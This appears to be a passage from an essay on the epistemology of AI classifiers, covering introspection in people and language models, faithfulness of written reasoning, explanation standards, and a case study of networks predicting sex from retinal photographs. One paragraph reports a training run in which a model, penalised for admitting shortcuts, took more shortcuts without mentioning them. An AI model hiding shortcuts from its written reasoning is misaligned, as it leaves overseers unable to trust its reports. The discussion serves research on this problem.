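A classification rarely has anything as good as a proof. The nearest equivalent is an independent check of the particular case, such as a biopsy of a mole or an experiment to determine a protein's shape. Such a check can justify the classification however the classifier reached it. But people wanted classifiers because these checks are often slow, expensive or destructive, like cutting open a chick to confirm its sex.

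Most verdicts therefore depend on a held-out test, which doesn't prove that any single verdict is correct. Duede's way of avoiding the opacity problem works for the knots because the researchers proved a theorem that didn't depend on the network, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only the model's verdict and test record.

### What does the classifier itself know?

A critic might object that this view is about credit, whereas the contrast between discovery and pattern matching was supposed to be about what the classifier understands. Even if AlphaFold deserves a share of the credit for 200 million structures, it may know nothing about proteins. Clark and Khosrowi concede that AlphaFold doesn't know its predictions might help to cure disease, but they say it is enough if some members of the collective understand and interpret the results.

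The best reply is that a scientific community can know something even if the classifier that produced it doesn't. The philosopher Alexander Bird defends a view of scientific knowledge on which what matters is the role a claim plays in science, rather than whether it is in any particular person's mind. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* applies this view to AlphaFold. It begins with three claims that can't all be true:

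1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Nothing is scientific knowledge if no human being has any way of accessing it.

The paper rejects the third claim. It proposes that AlphaFold has picked up a general principle of protein folding, and that science knows this principle although no scientist does.

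That is more than the reply needs. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold has learned such a principle, and admits that it might instead rely on shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins really fold. It would be easier to give up the second claim, which the paper defends by comparing an unexplained prediction to the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. That belief is very likely to be true but isn't knowledge. The comparison is weak because someone would believe the same about the winning ticket, whereas AlphaFold predicts different structures for different proteins. If its predictions are reliable for proteins of a certain kind, scientists can know the structure of one of them even if no person or machine knows the principle behind it.

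The same is true of Eric. He knows that his instructions led to certain distances and angles, but he doesn't know why they matter. His team's knowledge is no less for that. Contributors who can't give the reasons for a whole finding are not new in science. People in large research projects routinely rely on one another's knowledge, and some papers from the particle physics laboratory CERN list thousands of team members.

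However, this reply works only if someone else in the inquiry can interpret the results and judge whether they are sound. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that with the latest AI systems, a scientist's role can shrink to little more than setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. In such an inquiry, most of the reasons would have to come from the models.

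## How well people and models explain their verdicts, and whether models owe more

If models are to supply most of the reasons in an inquiry, it matters whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its verdict. Scientists can fail to meet this standard, though people tend to assume that they meet it and models don't. A dermatologist who calls a mole suspicious can give a process explanation, such as that its border is uneven, while the mole classifier can only output the same label again. But she could give that explanation sincerely and still be wrong about what led to her verdict. Psychologists have documented mistakes of this kind since at least 1931.

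### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

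Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They might say they chose a pair of stockings for its fine weave, for example, but not for its place on the table, because that doesn't seem a plausible reason. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation made much the same mistakes about causes as people who had been in it, which suggests that both groups were relying on common sense. Polanyi had said that people know things they can't put into words, and Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes give explanations that go beyond what they can know.

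They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to scientific discovery. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Once they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that Maier's hint had helped. One psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

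These experiments don't prove that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that the position of the items may only partly explain the shoppers' choices, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process.

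Bortolotti (2017) offers two other readings of the shoppers' answers in *Stranger than Fiction*, though she thinks Nisbett and Wilson's is the most plausible. The position of the right-hand pair may have made it look brighter. A shopper who said she chose it because it was the brightest would then be right about her reason, even though the pair wasn't actually the brightest. Or she may have taken "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice, and looked for a good reason instead of a cause.

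The first of these readings matters for classification. A dermatologist may be right that she called a mole suspicious because its border looked uneven, even if she doesn't know why it looked uneven to her.

### The weights people use and the weights they report

To measure how accurate people are, researchers need to know how they really choose. Suppose that someone renting a home cares mostly about size and a little about the kitchen. If each feature has a score from 0 to 1, her choices might follow the rule

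value of a home = 0.75 × size + 0.20 × kitchen.

A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 for size, 0.2 for kitchen) scores about 0.72. A smaller one with a perfect kitchen (0.4 and 1) scores 0.50, so she chooses the large one. Anyone who saw enough of her choices could estimate the two weights and compare them with the ones she says she used.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately more than 700 Americans could report what had influenced their choices. Each person made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described in a table by nine features, and then rated how much each feature had mattered. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the weights used and the weights reported. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means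 there is no such relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

People found it harder to report how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

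About half the people choosing homes had used a single feature, so they could achieve a high correlation just by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. A more serious worry is that people might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed one person's choices to another and paid the second person for working out the first one's weights accurately. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people who had made the choices therefore seem to have known something that the choices alone didn't reveal. Introspection is a plausible source, although they might also have drawn on memories of earlier choices.

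One reason people did so well here and so badly with the stockings is that the table listed all the features that could matter, whereas a shopper had to think of something as odd as position. The participants had also been told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their own mental processes because they are attending to something else. He compares this to an experiment in which people concentrating on another task failed to see a gorilla walk through the scene. The evidence for his idea is still circumstantial, and he expects attention to reveal only the larger steps in a person's thinking, such as calling examples to mind, not the computations underneath.

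Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves did not predict it. A scientist who is sure she knows why she reached a verdict may be right, but her confidence is poor evidence that she is.

### The same question for a language model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave a similar test to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They invented 100 choosers who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. For each chooser, a computer picked five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 50 choices by each chooser. The training examples never stated the weights.

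The model had learned most of the preferences. In a new set of choices, the weights it used had a correlation of 0.84 with the random weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to imagine making Macbeth's decision and to report only how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used.

Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from what most people like. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions of GPT-4o without the fine-tuning, and its answers correlated at only 0.10 with the fine-tuned model's weights. The model also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at its choices, because the conversations were separate.

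Training then improved the reports. After the researchers showed the model correct reports for half of the choosers, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. For 100 new choosers, whose preferences came from the model rather than the researchers, the correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71.

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to describe the preferences as a side effect of teaching it to act on them, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the model introspected. They note that 0.74 is close to the best figure for people, about 0.80, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the choosers to calculate one correlation. When Morris and colleagues analysed everyone's weights together, the strength of the relationship was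 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. These figures are more comparable with the model's 0.74, though still not exactly equivalent.

The tasks differed too. People reported on their own preferences across nine features and could remember choosing, while the model reported on preferences researchers had just given it, across five features, with no record of its choices in front of it. Nobody trained the people to report their weights. These figures shouldn't be used to rank people and models, but they are enough to refute the claim that people can give accurate process explanations and models can't.

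### From choosing a flat to reading a mammogram

Neither experiment involved scientific classification. Which home someone should choose depends on what she wants, and the researchers had already described every relevant feature in words. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has no such list of features. Her verdict depends largely on processing in her visual system, and Morris and colleagues cite the early stages of vision as an example of processing that nobody can directly report.

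Many chick sexers claim to have no idea how they decide, yet the veteran Heimer Carlson could circle the part of a picture that mattered. Experts can probably tell others where to look more easily than they can describe how their eyes and brains process what they see.

The mole classifier can't explain its verdicts in words, because it has no language. Neither can most of the image classifiers in this debate, unlike language models and people. But outsiders can experiment on a network in ways that would be impossible with a radiologist. They can show it the same mammogram a thousand times, with a different patch blurred each time, and it will not get tired or remember the last version. These experiments reveal which parts of the image affect the verdict. Researchers need such experiments for people too. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting shoppers' choices rather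 than by asking them.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a process explanation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince the reader, and faithful ones, which reflect what produced the answer. The shoppers' explanations were plausible but unfaithful.

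Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. For example, they might add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* notes that language models can fail causal tests of faithfulness. Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies of written reasoning have mostly tested whether a model mentions every important influence without being asked. Their own experiment tested what a model could report when asked, which may be more than it volunteers.

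Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (cutting corners on a task) was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

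A hospital that punished doctors for admitting mistakes could expect something similar. In both cases, fewer admissions of fault are not good evidence of better work, and someone has to compare what the classifier reports with what it does.

### The argument for equal treatment

In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should come into use unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It may seem unfair to demand this of machines when people's accounts of themselves are so uneven.

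Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. Their argument runs roughly as follows, though they leave the fourth step implicit:

1. People who make decisions often can't accurately describe the processes that led to them.
2. Others accept those decisions anyway, as long as they come with ordinary reasons.
3. AI systems can come with explanations that are at least as informative as those reasons.
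4. No other difference between people and AI systems justifies asking more of the systems.
5. So nobody should ask more of AI systems than of people.

Zerilli and colleagues explain what they mean by ordinary reasons using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night. A physicist could in principle describe the matter in her body, and a biologist could describe how her brain works. Her friends would say that she wants to buy a home and thinks she spent too much last week. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance, which explains what something does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims.

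Zerilli and colleagues think an AI system's decisions need explanations at a similar level. A refused applicant might learn which facts counted most against her, or what would have changed the result. They support a legal right to an explanation, but think that requiring explanations to describe a system's inner workings could keep accurate systems out of medicine and law, where such systems might do the most good. London's argument about medical treatments has a similar aim.

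People may ask more of machines because they overestimate how well they understand one another, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

The first step of the argument does not hold for every decision, since Morris and colleagues have shown that people can describe some deliberate choices rather well. However, Zerilli and colleagues are mostly discussing hunches, such as a loan officer's first impression of a well-dressed applicant. Expert classification by eye is also fast and hard to put into words, so the step probably holds for much of it.

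### When somebody needs to see the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for some cases. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had software that adjusted its angle. When a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle, the software pushed the nose down.

From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is good at its own level, but it omits what investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue, and Zerilli and colleagues accept, that decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. People can examine an algorithm's design more easily than a brain's wiring. They can also change the design, which makes them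 more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does. By default, they should therefore demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that people's behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. Their example is a patient who involuntarily shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder. It would be misleading to explain this by what the patient wants. They answer that the principle is the same for people and machines, but that scientists can follow it much more often with machines.

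This argument is convincing for the aircraft but less so for a trained network, because the engineers who designed the network did not choose what it would learn. They can list millions of connection strengths without knowing why the network called one mole suspicious. The argument also concerns what investigators need after a failure, so it doesn't show that every verdict should come with a description of the design.

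Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about networks. Zerilli and colleagues assume that explanations from the intentional stance will be available, but for some networks there may be none. Imagine a network that detects dogs from 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities it calculates on the way to a verdict might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where x₁ is the colour of the first pixel, and so on. This quantity doesn't correspond to an ear or a tail, or to anything else that has a name. Nobody can say what the network "believes" when the quantity is large. A second program could produce an approximate explanation in words, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to fall back on explanations of the design.

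They are right that an explanation in terms of beliefs may be unavailable, but the design would not help much either, because it consists of more formulas like the one above. A person who recognises a dog presumably also relies on intermediate steps that have no names, and we still believe that she saw a dog. She is trustworthy because she is nearly always right about dogs, and a network could be trustworthy for the same reason.

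### Equal explanations, unequal assurance

A better objection to the argument for equal treatment concerns its fourth step. Two explanations can be equally informative and still leave different amounts of doubt. When a plankton specialist says that she went by a cell's shape, nobody suspects her of going by the brand of film in the camera, as the machines partly did. People know from long experience how others make mistakes through tiredness, prejudice or haste, and can watch for it. They know much less about how a particular network fails, so when it gives the same short answer, they can rule out fewer possible mistakes.

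Familiarity can also make people too trusting. Bortolotti describes a director who says she hired Tim instead of Arya because he was more confident and had more experience, although Arya had performed just as well and had as much experience. The explanation sounds so normal that it may hide a bias the director isn't aware of. The remedy for unfamiliar mistakes is to look for them, so the unfamiliarity of models' mistakes justifies testing models more. The need for this extra testing shrinks as people learn how a model fails.

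Giving a reason can also change how a person judges later cases. If a dermatologist says that she referred a patient because of an uneven border, her colleagues will expect her to refer the next patient with a similar mole, and she will probably try to be consistent. Her explanation may have been partly a guess about the first case, but it can become true of later ones because she acts on it. This resembles Brandom's idea that a speaker takes on commitments. By contrast, a program that explains an image classifier's verdicts has no effect on the classifier, so a doctor would be wrong to treat its explanations as promises about future cases.

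This is a real advantage of human explanations, but not every person has it, and a model could have it too. People often fail to follow their stated reasons. A language model's explanation can influence its answers later in the same conversation, and developers could train a model to follow the standards it states. People can test whether a classifier keeps to its reasons by collecting cases that the reasons should cover and comparing the verdicts.

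### Asking why the verdict is correct

All these arguments concern how a classifier reached its verdict, but someone who has to act on the verdict may care more about why it is correct. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites Henin and Le Métayer's argument that explanation and justification differ in kind, and that an algorithmic decision system needs justification to be legitimate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring, where the raw output of technical explanation tools does not give a customer knowledge she can use to protect her interests. A justification could give her that knowledge, and language models could in principle write one.

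The argument for this demand is that models often use substitutes for what matters. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on an algorithm that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. It used each patient's expected medical costs to measure need. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Someone could have known exactly how it calculated the costs without realising this, because they would also have had to know how costs related to need.

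Suppose a hospital adds a second model to its mole classifier. The second model takes the verdict, the photograph and the patient's records, and writes the best medical case for the verdict, without trying to describe what the classifier did. A mathematician's proof doesn't usually describe how she found the theorem either, so this isn't necessarily cheating. In the simple version of Reichenbach's distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification, the second model contributes to justification.

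The written case for a verdict can give a doctor a reason to reject it, though a reliabilist might object that only the classifier's test record matters. If the case is that the mole has doubled in size, and the doctor notices that the two photographs show different moles, she should not rely on that verdict even if the classifier is right 95% of the time.

The more worrying objection is that a fluent model can write a persuasive case for a wrong verdict. How much these cases help depends on how well doctors can tell good ones from bad. Suppose that 90 of 100 verdicts are correct, and that a doctor who reads the written cases rejects five of the ten wrong verdicts and two of the 90 correct ones. She accepts 93 verdicts, of which 88 are correct, so accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%. If she rejected wrong and correct verdicts at the same rate, accuracy would stay at 90%, and she might trust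 the verdicts more without good reason. A hospital would need to measure how often its doctors reject wrong and correct verdicts before relying on the written cases.

The demand for explanation must also be weaker for classification than for decisions about credit or care. A decision to refuse a loan is correct because of facts about the applicant, which a bank can state. A mole is cancerous because of the state of its cells, which an ordinary photograph doesn't show. A dermatologist who points to an uneven border is also relying on evidence of cancer, not on what makes the mole cancerous. People can ask either classifier for good evidence for its verdict, but no more. Neither needs a medical explanation of the uneven border to be right about the mole.

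### Knowledge, fairness and the chance to object

Knowledge depends mainly on whether the verdict is true and whether the person relying on it has good reason to think so. A test record can provide such a reason, and evidence about the particular case can strengthen or defeat it. A process explanation matters less directly. If it reveals that a plankton classifier relied on the brand of film, the classifier's test record is no longer a good reason to expect the same accuracy with another camera. Someone with strong test results from the new camera could do without the explanation.

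A set of verdicts can be unfair even when each one has an acceptable justification. Suppose a hospital's model refers patients from one district to a specialist when their risk of cancer is above 2%, but patients from another district only when it is above 4%. Either threshold might be reasonable, but a patient with a risk of 3% would get a different answer depending on where she lived, and she couldn't learn this from the justification for her own case. Someone would have to compare many decisions to discover it. Checking whether the model uses addresses isn't enough, because where people live may affect their risk.

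Accountability requires that a patient be able to challenge the decision. *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest an unrecorded rule, input or authority, though a record doesn't by itself give anyone the right to object. A justification that a second model writes afterwards is not enough, because its stated reasons may have played no part in the decision. A patient could then refute all of them without changing the classifier's verdict.

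*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* proposes a way around this problem in VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The system separates reasoning from language understanding and requires a language model to produce explicit statements that people can audit. Users can follow each step, find a mistake and correct or override the decision. If the system works as intended, its justification is also its process explanation.

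This kind of design suits clinical trials because their organisers state in advance who can take part. It would be much harder to build when nobody can yet state the reasons for a verdict, as when networks first identified people's sex from photographs of the retina.

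## The case of sex read from retinal photographs

Doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s, but they never learned to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks that could tell them apart. They were looking for risk factors for heart disease and had the networks predict several, including sex, age, smoking and blood pressure. The networks predicted sex with an "area under the curve" of 0.97. This surprised ophthalmologists when the work came out in a journal in 2018, and nobody could say how the networks did it.

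Researchers have since studied whether the retina carries information about sex, which features carry it, and why those features differ between men and women. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and the answers so far vary widely in quality.

### What a score of 0.97 means

Suppose a network gives every photograph a score for how likely it is to show a man's eye. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman's:

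AUC = P(score of a man's photograph > score of a woman's photograph)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose three men's photographs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two women's score 0.6 and 0.2. The man's score is higher in five of the six possible pairs of a man and a woman, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But if the network classifies everyone who scores above 0.5 as a man, it gets only three of the five people right.

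If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. Some later papers wrongly report it as 97% accuracy.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested how well ophthalmologists could tell sex from retinal photographs without special training. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. The share of correct answers is directly comparable to an AUC. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right, no better than chance, and 31 people who knew nothing about retinas got 52.0%.

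### Is the information really in the retina?

A high score on held-out photographs shows that something in them correlates with sex, but that something might not be in the retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in the letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result and that Poplin's team had not shared its model. Ophthalmologists were speculating about what the model had used. One whimsical suggestion was traces of mascara or eyelashes.

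If nearly all the women in the photographs wore mascara and none of the men did, a network that detected mascara would be reliable for people like them. A reliabilist could accept that its classifications justify beliefs about who is a woman, but they would not support the belief that men's and women's retinas differ. Poplin and colleagues tested their networks on two groups, 12,026 people from a British research project and 999 patients from an American eye-screening service, and the networks scored 0.97 on both. But the training photographs came from the same two sources, so a misleading cue could easily have been present in both training and testing.

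Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on the British photographs and made it public. It was right 82.9% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 on the bell-curve assumption. This showed that others could get a similar result, but the network might still be relying on a cue peculiar to that collection.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, who were clinicians, built a network with a Google service that requires no coding. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on photographs of British research volunteers and classified 86.5% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The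 network was right about 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others.

Korot and colleagues also tested the network on 714 photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade, and it still got 77.0% right. They think it was responding to slight variations in brightness that people can't see. They may be right, but one would also expect a signal from an artefact to survive when the anatomy is hard to make out.

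More recent studies cover other populations and other kinds of image. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from ordinary retinal photographs of a varied group of clinic patients, and 0.90 from three-dimensional retinal scans. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, trained seven network designs on retinal photographs of German adults from 18 study centres. All seven reached an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 on people who were not in the training data.

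Poplin and colleagues described their work as using deep learning "to discover new knowledge", and the new fact was that retinal photographs carry information about sex. The networks labelled individual photographs but never stated this fact. People inferred it when they compared the labels with the patients' records and saw that the agreement was far too good to be chance. Anyone who thinks a discoverer must grasp reasons will credit the people. But like Bell Burnell when she saw the scruff on her chart, they couldn't say what the signal was. Duede and Friedman would still call the finding a discovery, because it revealed a gap in knowledge.

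### Finding the features

Poplin and colleagues tried to find the features with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 heat maps for sex without knowing what the maps were meant to explain. They agreed that 78% highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and that 71% highlighted blood vessels. They could mark more than one feature per map, and they marked half the maps as highlighting nonspecific features. A heat map can show that the optic disc mattered, but not whether its size, shape or colour did. These maps also came from separate, smaller networks, because the networks that scored 0.97 were not built to produce heat maps.

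Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how each position changed their network's output. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the retina did in about half. They then marked the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes of the two and the distance between them overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. Finally, they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angles at which blood vessels leave the disc differed between men and women.

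A group in Japan worked without any network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, the paper to which Dieck's letter replied, took measurements that eye researchers already used and checked whether they differed between 76 men and 36 women. One was the redness of the area around the disc:

redness = R ÷ (R + G + B)

where R, G and B are the average amounts of red, green and blue light. On the side of the disc nearest the fovea, the men's averages were 139.5, 91.4 and 40.3, which gives a redness of about 0.51. The women's were 149.2, 105.6 and 51.9, which gives 0.49. The men also had rounder discs, and one of their main arteries ran further from the centre of the retina. A formula combining several such measurements had an AUC of 0.78.

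Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita and colleagues tested about 40 measurements on the same people without allowing for chance findings. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 40 tests. Yamashita and colleagues found 25, so chance can't explain them all, but many of the 25 are colours of neighbouring patches and amount to much the same finding. Delavari's stronger objection is that the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so their success doesn't show that any network uses them. Yamashita and colleagues agree, and say they did not intend to trace the AI's process.

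Delavari and colleagues started from a network instead. They worked as follows:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. It had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. A second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels, did no better than chance.
2. They made heat maps, and also had the computer alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From this they wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
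3. They measured the features in 100 new photographs. Nine of the 14 differences were significant.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and confirmed five. Men's vessels had more branching points, more branches and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the disc was darker in men.

The last step was essential. In the first 100 photographs, men averaged 371 branching points and women 327, a gap about as large as the typical variation among people of the same sex. In the next 400, the averages were 349 and 333, and the gap was only 0.3 times that variation. Effects picked out from a small sample tend to be exaggerated. Two of the five confirmed differences only narrowly passed the usual test of significance.

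The brightness finding is probably the most secure, because Yamashita's group had already found, using a different method, that less light of every colour, on average, came from the area beside the disc in men. (Dieck and colleagues saw no colour difference, but they had adjusted their photographs in a way that reduces it.) The vessel findings are less certain. Roa and colleagues measured vessels near the disc in more than 28,000 photographs and found them slightly denser in women. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports no difference between the sexes near the centre of the retina, and describes earlier results as inconsistent. These studies measured different regions in different ways, so they don't refute Delavari's result, but they make it hard to say simply that men have more vessels.

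Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to the ophthalmologists and novices they had tested earlier. Everyone saw a short presentation and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, which took about 15 minutes. Afterwards the ophthalmologists got 65.9% of new pairs right and the novices 66.2%. Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz that taught people to look at vessel angles. The 210 people who took it averaged 54%, but they judged single photographs, which is harder. Someone who gets 66% of pairs right should get about 61% of single photographs right.

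This result fits the view that experts are trained pattern recognisers. An ophthalmologist usually knows whether her patient is a man or a woman, so she has seen thousands of labelled examples. They didn't teach her to tell male retinas from female ones, presumably because nobody asked her to guess and then corrected her, as Johnny's father did with the swans and geese. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the presentation and how much from the practice, because nobody had one without the other. The five differences would give an AUC of only about 0.65 even if they were independent and people could measure them perfectly, so people may have learned something from the practice pairs that wasn't in the presentation.

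Duede's idea that networks can supply hints also fits this case better than the aftershock case, because Delavari's hypotheses did come from the network and the measurements that supported them did not depend on the network being right. Clark and Khosrowi would presumably divide the credit, since the network supplied a difference it had picked up from the labels, the researchers put it into words, and the measurements eliminated nine of their 14 hypotheses.

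### How much is still unexplained

All the following figures are AUCs or shares of pairs correctly judged, so they measure the same ability, but on different photographs.

| Classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training (Delavari and colleagues) | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 0.66 |
| The network that suggested the features | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Measured features, young adults (Yamashita and colleagues) | 0.78 |
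| Measured features, adults of 40 and over (the same group) | 0.80 |
| Networks trained on the German photographs (Roa and colleagues) | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| The clinicians' network (Korot and colleagues) | 0.93 |
| The original networks (Poplin and colleagues) | 0.97 |

The trained ophthalmologists did about as well as the network used to decide what to teach them. But that network had far less training data than the best networks, and what else the best networks use is still unknown. Classification from measured features gets about 20 pairs in 100 wrong, compared with three for the original networks. The features in the table are in the retina, so mascara can't explain the whole signal, but mascara or a more plausible artefact could still explain part of the gap in error rates.

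Yamashita's group suspects that there is no single missing feature and that the networks combine a great many small differences. Some arithmetic shows that this could work. If a feature differs between the sexes by d times its typical variation within each sex, and it follows a bell curve, then n independent features of this kind together give

AUC = Φ(d√n ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With d = 0.3, as for the branching points, one feature gives 0.58 and ten give 0.75. It takes about 80 to reach 0.97. Nobody has shown that the networks do this, and a few large differences that no one has thought to measure would explain the scores equally well. But if it is right, a complete answer to "which features?" would be a list too long for anyone to use by eye.

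### Why men's and women's retinas differ

Yamashita and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the area around the disc is darker in men because their choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, is thinner, so its large red vessels show through. They also cited evidence that women's eyeballs are shaped more like rugby balls, which would bring the arteries closer to the centre of the retina. These explanations are plausible and draw on independent measurements of eyes, but they don't explain why the choroid and the eyeball differ between men and women.

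Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes and each of their cells switches one off, which might create a patchwork among the light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network had relied on the patchwork, it should not have classified them as women, but it did so for 33 of 36. The test ruled out this explanation even though nobody understood how the network worked.

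Puberty is another candidate. For *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues photographed the same 109 schoolchildren every year. The AUC for predicting sex from measured features was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5, 0.46 a year later, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The rise comes at about the age when puberty begins, which suggests that sex hormones may be involved. But the researchers didn't measure hormones, and other things change at that age too.

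Body size doesn't seem to explain why sex can be read from retinal photographs. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, used measurements of the retina to score 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The score had almost no correlation with height among men (0.01) or women (−0.04). Its correlations with the length of the eye were weak (−0.12 and −0.13), each accounting for less than 2% of the variation.

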